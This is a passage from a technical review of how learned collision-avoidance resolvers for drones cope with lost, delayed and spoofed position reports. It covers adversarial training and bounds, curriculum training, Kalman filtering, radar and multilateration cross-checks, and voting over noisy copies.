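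Repeating the last value keeps the intruder in the observation but freezes its position. Suppose two drones approach an intersection at right angles, both at 20 metres per second, and the intruder's reports stop when it is 100 metres from the intersection. Three seconds later, the ownship is 100 metres from the intersection. The observation shows both drones at the same distance, so speeding up to cross first may seem reasonable. But the intruder is actually 40 metres from the intersection, and speeding up would reduce the separation. A network with memory could learn to detect the fault, because an aircraft that reports a speed of 20 metres per second should not stay in the same place.

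An extrapolated value avoids the frozen position and works well until the intruder manoeuvres. In *With Whom to Communicate* (2020), drones that did not exchange flight plans assumed that the others would keep a constant velocity. This caused no collisions in two of the test scenarios, but other scenarios required communication. A network cannot tell an extrapolated position from a measured one, so it has no basis for leaving extra room. Extrapolation can also keep an aircraft in the observation long after it has landed, unless the software sets a time limit.

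Giving the network the age of each report solves part of this problem. It can learn that when an extrapolated position has an age of 12 seconds, the intruder may be several hundred metres to either side, and that the same position with an age of one second is much more reliable. It can learn this only if ages vary during training. An age counted from a message's arrival omits any delay before transmission.

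The last option is to remove the intruder from the attention calculation. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the highest-scoring intruder raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The network then concentrates on a less important aircraft, which is correct if the most important one has really left, as it usually has in training. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (Aloor and Balakrishnan, 2026) removes each aircraft from the network's input when it reaches its goal, so that it no longer counts in conflict calculations. In this kind of training, an aircraft is missing from the input only when it is no longer a danger.

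An extrapolated position with its age therefore seems the best choice for short gaps, although confirming this would require a direct comparison of all five options with the same resolver. None of them helps with an aircraft whose reports have never arrived, because the software has no record of it.

### When only one aircraft hears the other

Report loss can be one-sided. Aircraft A may receive B's reports while B receives none of A's, for example because A's transmitter is weak or B's receiver has more interference. If each aircraft has an independent 90% chance of receiving a report from the other in a given second, there is an 18% chance that exactly one does and only a 1% chance that neither does.

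This is a particular problem for resolvers that learned to share the work of avoidance. Suppose two drones, A and B, are each 200 metres from a right-angled crossing and flying at 20 metres per second. If A slows by 7.7 metres per second and B speeds up by the same amount, they pass 102 metres apart, just outside a 100-metre minimum. If B has not received A's reports and holds its speed, they pass 66 metres apart. A has good data about B, but it makes only its half of a shared manoeuvre. MVP is less exposed because its formula calculates a velocity change large enough for the ownship to resolve the conflict alone.

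A can still slow further if later reports show in time that B isn't speeding up. The outcome is worse if A has learned that aircraft in B's position give way, because A then holds its speed and waits for a manoeuvre that B has no reason to make. Aircraft could reduce the danger by broadcasting a list of the aircraft whose reports they are receiving. A would then know when to act alone, but the lists would add to the radio traffic.

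Mathematical guarantees can also depend on mutual detection. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones in a swarm never come closer than a set distance. The proof relies on any two drones close enough to risk breaching that distance sensing each other and each limiting its own movement, so it does not cover a pair in which only one drone does this.

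### Tests with learned resolvers

Very few published studies test learned conflict resolvers for aircraft or drones with late or missing reports. Many rule the problem out by assumption. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), for example, assumes that aircraft share their states openly. Vlaskin and colleagues (2025) add random position noise, and Zongo and Wei alter the reported values but not when they arrive.

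Fremond and colleagues published the most relevant test in March 2026. They designed resolvers for a ground-based service that manages drones and air taxis. Each resolver controls only the aircraft that cooperate, which all share one transformer policy. During training, they disturbed the data with positioning noise, communication loss and sensor defects. The most resilient version was trained with several of these disturbances and had a third as many critical safety violations as a baseline trained in ideal conditions.

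This threefold reduction is much larger than the improvement Vlaskin and colleagues found from training with position noise alone. One possible reason is that a network can do little about random noise except widen its margins, but it can learn a distinct response to an aircraft whose reports have stopped. The result doesn't settle this, because the training used a mixture of disturbances and most of the reduction could be due to the sensor defects. The ratio also doesn't show how many violations remain.

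The same resolver stayed robust when cooperative aircraft mixed with uncooperative ones whose intentions did not change. It was modestly vulnerable when all the traffic was uncooperative and intentions did change. These results are mildly encouraging for one-sided loss too, because an aircraft that has not received the ownship's reports resembles an uncooperative intruder in that neither will do its share of the avoiding. Fremond and colleagues still judged it hazardous to mix drones with airliners and light aircraft under this kind of service, because the short look-ahead left too little time to react.

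Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden tested air taxis that received no intruder data, which represents a complete loss for the affected aircraft rather than occasional gaps. In a related field, *LEARN* (2025) tested a learned navigation policy for miniature drones by making them exchange their states less often. The drones reached their goals in more than 95% of runs when flying straight and more than 85% when they had to swap places. But they flew at under 1 metre per second on average, so a position report one second old was typically wrong by less than a metre.

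Tests of methods that do not use learning are more thorough. *RVC-NMPC* (2025), which plans each drone's path by repeated optimisation, varies message delay and frequency separately, with 100 flights of four drones for every combination. *DREAM* (2023), another path planner, drops each message with a fixed probability and gives the rest an exponentially distributed delay. With a mean delay of one second, about 5% of the delivered messages would take more than three seconds, and some would arrive out of order. Either scheme would work equally well for testing a learned resolver.

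Delay seems to do most harm when there is little time to react. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) simulated 150 drones that avoid each other by solving an optimisation problem with safety constraints. In two of three scenarios, raising the delay from 1 second to 5 reduced the success rate from about 0.96 to just above 0.92. In the third, where drones on two circles flew directly towards each other, the success rate fell noticeably. The effects of a longer communication failure can spread through the traffic. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) cites a simulation of an air traffic network in which conflicts rose above their normal rate within a minute of a communication failure, and to at least four times that rate within five minutes.

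## Spoofed reports and training against worst-case errors

An attacker who spoofs reports can choose the errors that do the most harm, so a resolver that copes well with random sensor noise and lost messages may still fail against spoofing. Several research groups have therefore trained resolvers on the most harmful errors those resolvers could plausibly receive.

### Two kinds of false position

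False satellite signals can make an aircraft calculate and broadcast the wrong position. An attacker can also send false reports about an aircraft, real or invented, without interfering with any satellite receiver. ADS-B is open to such reports because its messages are neither authenticated nor encrypted, as Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) point out in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*.

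Suppose false signals make drone A compute a position 60 metres north of its true one. Every drone that receives A's reports then has one wrong entry in its observation. In A's own observation, every intruder appears 60 metres too far south. A's autopilot also steers by the false position, so if A is following an east–west route, the autopilot moves it 60 metres south of the route while its reports show it on the route.

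If the same false signals shift the reported positions of several neighbouring drones by the same amount, their relative positions stay correct, so they can still avoid each other but not aircraft outside the affected area.

A report of an aircraft that does not exist adds an entry to the observation but leaves the real positions correct. The resolver may slow down or turn to avoid the false aircraft, which can bring the ownship closer to real traffic. In an attention network, the extra entry also takes attention weight away from real intruders. Learned planners for groups of robots have a similar weakness because they choose each robot's action from the reported positions of the others. Tang, Zhou and colleagues study this weakness in *Robust Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems Against Position Deception Attacks*.

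### The worst observation within fixed bounds

The most detailed study of a learned resolver under spoofing, a March 2026 paper by Zongo and colleagues, deals with drones misled about their own positions. In BlueSky, the drones fly along two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that cross and later merge. They enter each route at random intervals of at least 30 seconds. Once a second, the resolver can raise or lower a drone's speed by 5 knots, within a range of 7.5 to 36 metres per second.

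The observation has one row for the ownship and one for each of up to five intruders within 500 metres. Each row holds two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action, so a full observation has 36 numbers. At each step, the simulator supplies a false state $\Xi$ with probability $R$, called the corruption level, and the true state $S$ otherwise. The size of the errors does not depend on $R$.

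Every number in the false observation must stay within a fixed bound $\kappa$ of its true value. The bounds are 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. With an error of 60 metres along both axes, an aircraft appears 85 metres from its true position. The apparent distance between two aircraft can therefore be wrong by up to 170 metres, more than the NMAC threshold of 100 metres.

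Within these bounds, the simulator can move aircraft in the observation but cannot add or remove any, so the study does not cover invented aircraft. The simulated drones also stay on their true routes when their positions are false, so the study leaves out the autopilot's sideways deviation.

To choose the false observation, Zongo and colleagues use the value function $V(S)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $S$ onwards. For small changes, the value of the false observation is approximately

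$$V(\Xi) \approx V(S) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\,(\Xi_i - S_i).$$

Each term of the sum depends on only one input, so one can minimise the terms separately. If the value rises with an input, the lowest result comes from subtracting the full bound from that input. If the value falls, it comes from adding the full bound. In one formula,

$$\Xi = S - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla V),$$

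where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The predicted drop in value is $\sum_i \kappa_i\,|\partial V/\partial S_i|$.

Suppose the value rises by 0.004 for each metre an intruder moves east, falls by 0.001 for each metre it moves north, and rises by 0.01 for each extra metre per second of its speed. The formula moves the intruder 60 metres west and 60 metres north and lowers its speed by 2 metres per second. The predicted drop in value is 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.32, about a third of the extra penalty of 1 for an NMAC.

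The bounds form a box around the true state, and a poster by Zongo and colleagues describes the result as the corner of the box with the lowest value. A box with 36 dimensions has about 69 billion corners, but the formula picks one with a single gradient calculation. Other methods search for a harmful observation in repeated steps or train a second network to produce it.

Random noise would seldom produce such a combination of errors. Six aircraft have twelve position coordinates, and the chance that twelve independent random errors all have the harmful sign is 1 in 4,096. This is a reason to expect worst-case training to help more than the noise training described earlier.

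The formula is an approximation, and Zongo and colleagues prove that its error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L_V\lVert\kappa\rVert^2$, where $L_V$ limits how quickly the slopes of $V$ can change. Halving all the bounds cuts this maximum error to a quarter, but 60 metres is a large bound. The twelve position coordinates alone give $\lVert\kappa\rVert^2 = 43{,}200$ square metres, so to guarantee an error below 0.1, the slope could change by no more than 0.0000046 per metre for each metre moved.

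Near the NMAC threshold, the value function's slope probably changes much faster. The penalty jumps by 1 at 100 metres, and if the value function spreads that jump over 50 metres, its slope must change more than a hundred times as fast as the guarantee allows. The network's LeakyReLU units are made of straight-line segments, so they also cause sudden changes of slope, which the proof assumes do not occur. The formula therefore finds a low-valued observation with little computation, but it may not be the lowest-valued one when aircraft are close together.

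### Training against a frozen critic

Training has two phases. In the first, Zongo and colleagues train a network on exact observations with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The network has one output for the policy and another, the critic, that estimates $V$. They then freeze the network's weights.

In the second phase, they train a new network on a mixture of true and false observations, with $R$ between 0 and 0.5. The frozen critic supplies the gradient for every false observation. As in noise training, rewards depend on the true positions, so the new network gets no reward for separation that exists only in the false data.

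Freezing the critic keeps the false observations consistent while the new policy learns. But those observations target the old network's weaknesses, and the new network may have others. Zongo and colleagues do not describe a harder test that computes false observations from the new network's own critic.

The training also uses two penalties based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

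$$D(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. It is 0.34 if the policy gives the three speed actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 with the true observation, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 with the false one.

The invariance penalty, $D(\pi(\cdot|S)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot|\Xi))$, discourages the new policy $\pi$ from changing its action probabilities when the observation is false. With this penalty alone, the policy could minimize it by ignoring the observation and always giving the same probabilities, which would make the policy useless. The anchoring penalty, $D(\bar\pi(\cdot|S)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot|S))$, discourages this by keeping the new policy close to the frozen one, $\bar\pi$, when the observation is true. Both penalties have a weight of 0.01.

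### Results over 100 episodes

With exact data, the clean-trained and robust policies were about equally safe. The clean-trained policy kept NMACs near zero until the probability of corruption, $R$, reached about 0.25, and the robust policy did so until about 0.35. At $R = 0.95$, the clean-trained policy averaged about 18 NMACs per episode over 100 episodes, and the robust policy about 5. The robust policy also kept a larger minimum separation, and its advantage grew with $R$.

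The range with almost no NMACs therefore grew only modestly. Results at low $R$ are also easier to achieve than they may appear. The simulator decides independently at every one-second step whether to corrupt the observation, so a resolver mostly has to recover from brief interruptions. At $R = 0.35$, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average, and the chance that a given set of five consecutive observations is all false is 0.5%.

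At $R = 0.95$, the average run lasts 20 seconds, long enough for a drone at cruising speed to fly 400 metres. The errors also tend to stay in the same direction, because the formula gives similar results for similar traffic. This makes the result at $R = 0.95$ the closest to a sustained attack. The robust policy did much better there, but it still had 5 NMACs per episode, which is far from safe.

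Zongo and colleagues measured what each penalty contributed by training one version with only the invariance penalty and another with only the anchoring penalty. The invariance-only version had many NMACs even with exact data. The anchoring-only version did well at low corruption but deteriorated sharply once $R$ exceeded about 0.5. The version with both penalties did best overall.

The anchoring-only result suggests that training on false observations provides much of the benefit at moderate corruption, and that the invariance penalty matters more at high corruption. The comparison does not include a version trained on false observations with neither penalty, which would have tested this directly.

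Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not compare worst-case training with noise training or another robust method. Their results show that the whole procedure beats clean training, but it remains unknown whether the formula is better than random errors of the same size. The results do not cover spoofing combined with delay or loss.

### Valuing a false observation as if it were true

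The formula picks the false observation with the lowest value $V(\Xi)$, which is the expected reward if the traffic really were as the observation shows. But a false observation does not move any aircraft. It can do harm only by changing the resolver's action, and that action takes effect in the true state. The real value of a decision made from a false observation is

$$V_{\text{corrupt}}(S) = \sum_a \pi(a|\Xi)\,Q(S,a),$$

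where $Q$ has the same meaning as in noise training.

The observation with the lowest $V(\Xi)$ does not always do the most harm. Suppose an intruder is dangerously close and the ownship should slow down. Slowing down has a true value of −0.1, and holding speed has a true value of −0.9. The table compares two possible false observations, using invented numbers.

| False observation | Value if it were true | Chance of slowing down | Real value of the decision |
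|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder appears closer | −1.5 | 95% | −0.14 |
| Intruder appears farther away | −0.05 | 10% | −0.82 |

The formula would choose the observation with the closer intruder, even though the resolver responds correctly to that observation. The other observation is far more dangerous because it hides a real conflict. Training with the formula may therefore include too many false alarms and too few hidden conflicts.

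False alarms can cause accidents too, because a drone that slows down for a false intruder ahead may let a real one behind come too close. The results show that the training helps against this type of false observation. But valuing a false observation as if it were true is not justified in general, because the formula does not find the worst case for safety. A better method would look for the observation that minimises $V_{\text{corrupt}}(S)$, which requires gradients of the policy as well as estimates of $Q$.

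### How strong the performance bound is

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a resolver loses by acting on false observations, and this proof starts from $V_{\text{corrupt}}$. Let $B$ be the largest average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities with true and false observations, and suppose that every $Q(S,a)$ lies between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the false observation shifts at most $\sqrt{B/2}$ of the probability from some actions to others. Moving probability between actions costs at most $2Q_{\max}$ per unit, so the average loss from one corrupted decision is at most

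$$2Q_{\max}\sqrt{B/2} = Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

Corruption occurs with probability $R$ at each later step. Adding up the discounted losses gives the long-run bound:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k R\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B} = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

The paper applies this bound to a robust value that contains $V(\Xi)$, but the bound does not hold for that value. If a resolver always holds speed, whatever it observes, its $B$ is zero and the bound implies no loss. Yet the robust value is still below the ordinary one, because it is calculated as if the aircraft were in worse positions. The bound does hold for the reward a resolver loses through its choice of actions, provided that the average in $B$ covers the situations the misled resolver gets into.

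Even then, the bound is useful only if $B$ is extremely small. Two values between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ can never differ by more than $2Q_{\max}$, so a bound above that adds no information. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.35$, the factor $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ is 34.65. The bound is below $2Q_{\max}$ only if

$$34.65\sqrt{2B} < 2, \qquad B < 0.0017.$$

That allows hardly any change in behaviour. A policy already reaches the limit if it holds speed with probability 50% given the true observation and 53% given the false one, with the difference coming from one other action. To keep the loss to a tenth of $Q_{\max}$, $B$ would have to be about 0.000004. At $R = 0.95$, even the trivial bound requires $B$ below about 0.0002.

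Zongo and colleagues do not report their network's value of $B$. Training does little to make it this small, because with a weight of 0.01, a divergence of 0.0017 adds only 0.000017 to the training loss. The bound also applies to discounted reward, not the number of NMACs. The evidence for the method's safety therefore comes from the simulations, and the theory mainly explains why taking similar actions with true and false observations should help.

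### Action-robust training

In *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2024) of Cranfield University in England disturb the resolver's actions during training instead of its observations. They first measured how spoofing intended to cause conflicts affects geometric navigation methods, then trained a network to withstand it. In their tests, action-robust training produced more conflict-free paths and fewer conflicts on average than existing reinforcement learning methods.

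The training is a contest between two policies. One tries to fly safely and the other tries to make it fail, and the drone carries out a mixture of their actions:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{agent}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{opponent}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, if the agent commands a 20-degree right turn and the opponent commands a 20-degree left turn, the drone turns 16 degrees right. Training with this opponent can help against spoofing because a false observation also leads to a wrong action. An agent trained with imperfect execution may learn to leave more room.

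In a later study by the same group, training rewards fell and varied more as the disturbance increased from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.4$. The group chose $\alpha = 0.1$ because false observations disturbed the estimates of the critic trained at that value less than those of the other action-robust critics. Even so, this critic was about twelve times as sensitive to input changes as an ordinarily trained one. Training for tolerance of disturbed actions therefore does not guarantee stable estimates when observations are wrong.

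### Curriculum training

That later study is a revised version of the 2025 paper on antifragile learning, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*. In it, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) start with the action-robust policy and train it on false observations whose strength rises from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25, on the simulation's own scale. They generate each false observation in ten small steps, using an ordinary policy's gradient.

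At every stage, the method tries to keep the critic's errors similar to those of the stage before. The error in question is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which compares the critic's estimate with the reward that follows plus its next estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The method compares two equally large samples of TD errors by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between matching entries. For the samples (1, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 5), the distance is 0.67. Training reduces this distance so that the critic keeps what it learned from weaker errors. The full curriculum took 2.35 hours on one computer.

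In the first version of their paper, Panda and colleagues reported up to 15% more reward and over 30% fewer conflicts than with standard and robust methods, in tests that included GPS spoofing. The tests involved one learning drone among moving obstacles on set paths, rather than multiple drones sharing a policy.

In the revised version, the curriculum-trained policy completed 99–100% of its missions under a constant error in the drone's own position, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. That method was apparently another form of action-robust training, in which the opponent sometimes takes over the whole action. The remaining robust methods failed almost completely, and a policy with no robust training did better than several of them.

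Panda and colleagues count a mission as successful if the drone arrives within 500 steps, and they warn that success does not mean a flight without conflicts, so these percentages do not measure safety. A separate test, with eight obstacles and a constant position error of 0.05 units, measured conflicts. The action-robust starting policy had the most conflicts on average, and the curriculum-trained policies had fewer. But the error was a thirtieth of the drone's protective radius of 1.5 units. The same proportion of a 50-metre protected zone would be 1.7 metres, far less than ordinary satellite navigation errors in a city.

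In another test, the false position made the drone appear farther from a nearby obstacle than it was. The curriculum-trained policy's median number of steps to the goal was up to 22% lower than that of the best other robust method. It also had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a more accurate internal representation of the danger. A simpler possible explanation is that the simulated error grew as the drone approached an obstacle, so a policy that stayed farther away would have received smaller errors.

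Panda and colleagues emphasise that training did not include the kinds of spoofing used in the tests. This is encouraging, although they appear to have used results under a constant spoofing error to choose which stage of the curriculum to keep. They also offer a mathematical guarantee that performance changes little if a new attack produces TD errors similar to those in training. The proof assumes that similar TD errors imply similar traffic situations, but the standard inequality shows only that similar situations produce similar TD errors. A critic can make the same errors in two very different situations, so the guarantee does not hold as stated.

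The poor results of the other robust methods suggest that training on a single kind of error is risky. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) addresses this problem by switching among several robust policies.

### Why a slow drift is harder than random jumps

Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink when an attack persists in one direction, because real spoofing can move a reported position slowly and smoothly away from the truth. Suppose one drone follows 150 metres behind another, and the leader's reported position moves ahead of its true position by 1 metre per second. If the follower's resolver holds the apparent gap at 150 metres, the true gap shrinks to 90 metres after a minute, which is an NMAC even though the observed distance was safe throughout.

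The error in this example never exceeds 60 metres, which is within the bounds of the March 2026 study. However, the study randomly chooses between true and false observations anew every second. At $R = 0.35$, the follower would receive the true gap about two seconds in every three and could correct its speed. With a steady drift, it never receives the true gap, and each decision adds to the previous mistake.

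A drift is also harder to detect. If the random error in each report has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the difference between two successive errors has a standard deviation of about 14 metres. A sudden jump of 60 metres is more than four times that and stands out, while a drift of 1 metre per report is too small to distinguish from the noise. Averaging the reports does not remove the drift, and the track looks like that of a slightly faster drone. Software can detect the error only by comparing the track with a source the attacker has not affected, such as radar or the drone's motion sensors.

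A network with memory could learn to reject sudden jumps in position, but a smooth drift contains no impossible movement. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing in Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) monitor the critic's value estimates instead of the positions. They gradually moved a simulated drone's estimated position away from its true position over 50 time steps, and the value estimates fell clearly after the attack began. Their detector calculates the probability that the pattern of value estimates has recently changed. They report that it was more accurate than conventional spoofing detectors and had fewer false alarms and missed attacks.

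This works only if the drift changes the estimated value. In the two-drone example, the apparent gap stays at 150 metres while the true gap closes, so the critic's estimate would hardly change and the detector would have little to detect.

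## Filtering and correcting the data before the network acts

Noise training and worst-case training both change the network. A designer can also leave the network as it is and add software around it, to correct the data on their way in or the command on its way out. Four methods of this kind are:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Successive reports on one aircraft | A smoother position and velocity, with their likely errors | Lag in turns |
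| Voting | One observation | The most common action over several noisy copies | Every copy contains the same surveillance error |
| Overriding the action | An observation, the network's action and a limit on the error | The same action or a safer one | It looks only one second ahead |
| Correcting the observation | An observation and a limit on the error | The most dangerous traffic picture within that limit | False alarms when the data are good |

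### One step of a Kalman filter

Modern collision avoidance systems process sensor reports before acting on them. Software first turns the reports from each sensor into tracks, usually with a method such as the Kalman filter (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). It then works out which tracks belong to the same aircraft and uses the best source for each.

A Kalman filter stores an estimate of position and velocity, together with the likely error of each. For every new report, a prediction step moves the estimate forward to the time of the report, and an update step then shifts it part of the way towards the reported position.

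For example, a drone might fly east at 20 metres per second and report its position every second, with independent errors of standard deviation 20 metres. The filter allows for random accelerations of about 2 metres per second squared. Over successive reports, the errors in the filter's estimates settle at a standard deviation of 12 metres in position and 4 metres per second in velocity, with a covariance of 32 between them.

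Suppose the estimate is 1,000 metres along the route. The prediction for one second later is 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 metres, and its variance is

$$P^- = 144 + 2\times 32 + 16 + 1 = 225.$$

The four terms come from the old position error, its covariance with the velocity error, the velocity error itself and the possible acceleration. The prediction therefore has a standard deviation of 15 metres. The next report puts the drone at 1,050 metres. The filter weighs this against the prediction with the gain

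$$K = \frac{225}{225 + 400} = 0.36,$$

where 400 is the variance of a report. The new position is 1,020 + 0.36 × 30 = 1,030.8 metres. The gain for velocity works out at 0.08, so the new speed is 20 + 0.08 × 30 = 22.4 metres per second. The position variance falls back to (1 − 0.36) × 225 = 144, and the cycle repeats with the same gains.

The filter cuts the position error from 20 metres to 12. It helps even more with velocity, where its error is 4 metres per second, compared with 28 for a speed calculated from two successive positions. If a report is missing, the filter takes only the prediction step and the variance grows. After five seconds without a report, the standard deviation of the position is 32 metres. This value would be more useful to a network than the age of the report alone, because it also reflects the quality of the earlier data.

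Real drone data can need smoothing. In *Validation of e-Conspicuity and Conflict Detection and Resolution Services in GA-UAS Encounter*, Rahman, Porricelli and colleagues (2025) flew a light aircraft around a hovering drone and recorded the data the aircraft received. The drone's reported speed and track angle were zero most of the time, as they should be, but had sharp, irregular spikes. They propose using Kalman filters in future work. Track angle is a poor input for a hovering drone anyway, because the direction of a velocity close to zero is almost arbitrary.

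### Lag when an aircraft turns

The prediction step in this example projects the aircraft straight ahead, so the estimate lags during a turn. If the drone turns 90 degrees in six seconds, the filtered position ends up about 26 metres from the true one, on the outside of the turn, even if every report during the turn is exact. With random errors included, the filtered position is typically off by 31 metres across both horizontal directions, compared with 28 for the raw report, so the filter makes the data slightly worse for those few seconds.

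The lag depends on the gains. During a steady acceleration $a$, the filter has to raise its velocity by $aT$ at every update, and it can do so only if the reports keep running ahead of the predictions. With a velocity gain $K_v$, the lag that remains after each update is

$$\frac{(1-K)\,aT}{K_v}.$$

With gains of 0.36 and 0.08, a drone that keeps accelerating at 2.57 m/s² eventually gets about 21 metres ahead of its estimated position. Gains of 0.75 and 0.5 would reduce this lag to 1.3 metres, but the random error would be 17 metres, only slightly less than the 20 metres in the raw measurements.

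An interacting multiple model (IMM) filter avoids some of this compromise. It runs several filters side by side, for example one for straight flight and one for turns, and gives more weight to whichever has best predicted the latest reports. *Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception* (2024), which concerns catching intruding drones that manoeuvre a lot, found that an IMM filter tracked drones more accurately than the system it extended. An IMM filter would also be useful in conflict resolution, where aircraft turn or change speed because they are in conflict.

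### Trackers in front of neural networks

No published study appears to have tested a tracker that filters surveillance data before it reaches a neural network for keeping aircraft apart, so the evidence comes from related problems. Brittain and colleagues, for example, added ADS-B noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees, or 11 metres from north to south, directly to the positions their network received.

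Peterson, McLain and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Velocity Obstacle Avoidance for sUAS Trajectory Planning in a 2D Plane*, passed data through a Kalman filter before a geometric resolver used it. Ten drones started on a circle with a radius of 100 metres, and each flew to the opposite side at up to 5 metres per second. The drones lost half of each other's messages at random, and the messages that arrived had errors of 3 metres in position and 1 metre per second in velocity. Every run had collisions without the filter, but adding it brought the results close to those of the same resolver with perfect data.

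That is a large benefit, but the filter both smoothed the noise and filled the gaps, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Peterson and colleagues also used the filter's error estimates to widen the range of velocities the resolver had to avoid. This version had fewer collisions than the original resolver had with perfect data, but it took longer detours.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) combines a Kalman filter with a learned policy whose aim is to hit another aircraft. The filter converts noisy measurements from a camera on the interceptor into estimates of the target's relative position and velocity. The policy receives these estimates and a measure of confidence in them. Training on the raw measurements never produced a successful policy. A Kalman filter has also helped a learned policy steer a single drone around obstacles, as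 long as the noise had no bias.

The interception study used the same filter, with the same settings, in training and in flight. A learned resolver would probably also need to train with the filter it will use in flight. If it trained on exact positions, adding a tracker would replace the errors in the raw data with lag in turns, neither of which was in its training data.

Networks could also use more of what a tracker computes. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS, the collision avoidance system in most airliners, acts on a single best estimate of each aircraft's state. Its successor, ACAS X, acts on weighted samples of the possible states, which improves its performance.

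### Cross-checks between radar and ADS-B

Tracking a single source more carefully does not reveal false data in it. According to *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013), a Kalman filter treats false data as a genuine change of course if the attacker introduces them slowly enough. In the example above, a drift of 1 metre per second never moves a report more than 1.8 metres from its prediction, while ordinary noise typically moves it by 25 metres.

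A second sensor is more useful, because an attacker can broadcast false ADS-B reports but cannot easily make a radar receive an echo from an aircraft that isn't there. *Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) describes software that compares ADS-B tracks with radar tracks and flags any ADS-B aircraft that is within radar range but matches no radar track.

Comparing ADS-B reports with radar should catch most invented aircraft. It is worse at catching a real aircraft that reports the wrong position, because the check has to tolerate ordinary errors. If radar errors have a standard deviation of 100 metres and ADS-B errors 30 metres, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of 104 metres, and an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at 313 metres. An undetected shift of 300 metres is only 3% of the 5-nautical-mile minimum for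 airliners, but three times the 100-metre minimum in many drone studies. Averaging the difference over many radar scans would reveal smaller shifts, but this would take several minutes and could not reveal shifts smaller than the radar's own bias.

On airliners, a collision avoidance system must also validate another aircraft's ADS-B reports before using them, by interrogating that aircraft's transponder, as Katz and colleagues explain. The time until the reply gives the distance without satellite navigation.

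Small drones usually lack both checks. One substitute is multilateration, which calculates where a broadcast came from by comparing when it reaches several ground receivers. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) lists it among the proposed ways to validate ADS-B positions. It works against both false satellite signals and false broadcasts because the arrival times depend on the transmitter's actual position. The timing must be precise, since radio waves travel 60 metres in 0.2 microseconds. In a city, reflections off buildings can also distort the arrival times.

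Multilateration can detect a bad position and also replace it. In a University of Washington thesis, Larson combined ADS-B and multilateration positions using weighted averaging and a Kalman filter, and tracked a drone and a piloted aircraft in simulated conditions without reliable GPS. Direct tests against false reports are harder to find. *Stone Soup* (2025) presents multi-target tracking as a necessary safeguard against spoofed and jammed ADS-B, but its example treats recorded ADS-B positions as the truth and simulates radar detections from them.

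### Voting over noisy copies

The safety module that Guo and colleagues added to their en route resolver in 2021 leaves the reports alone and tests how firmly the network holds to its decision. At each decision, the module

1. scales every number in the observation to between 0 and 1
2. makes five copies and adds a separate random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every entry
3. runs the network five times on each copy, with dropout, a technique that switches off a random 20% or so of the units in certain layers
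4. draws one action for each copy, in proportion to how often the five runs chose it
5. carries out the action with the most votes among the five copies.

The network runs 25 times per decision, which is no burden in a 12-second cycle, and it needs no further training.

Guo and colleagues trained the network in one sector and tested it in three others with different routes and intersections. The table gives the average number of aircraft that left the sector without losing separation, over 50 simulations. The maximum was apparently 30.

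| Sector | No module | Noisy copies only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

The full module improved results in all three sectors, most of all in dense traffic, where it raised the result in sector C from 18.80 to 29.20. However, it was not the best version in any sector, and in sectors C and D each half alone did better than the full module.

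These tests varied the routes and the amount of traffic but used exact positions from the simulator. The results show that voting helps a network in an unfamiliar sector. They do not measure robustness to bad surveillance data, although Guo and colleagues list sensor and communication noise among the problems the module should handle.

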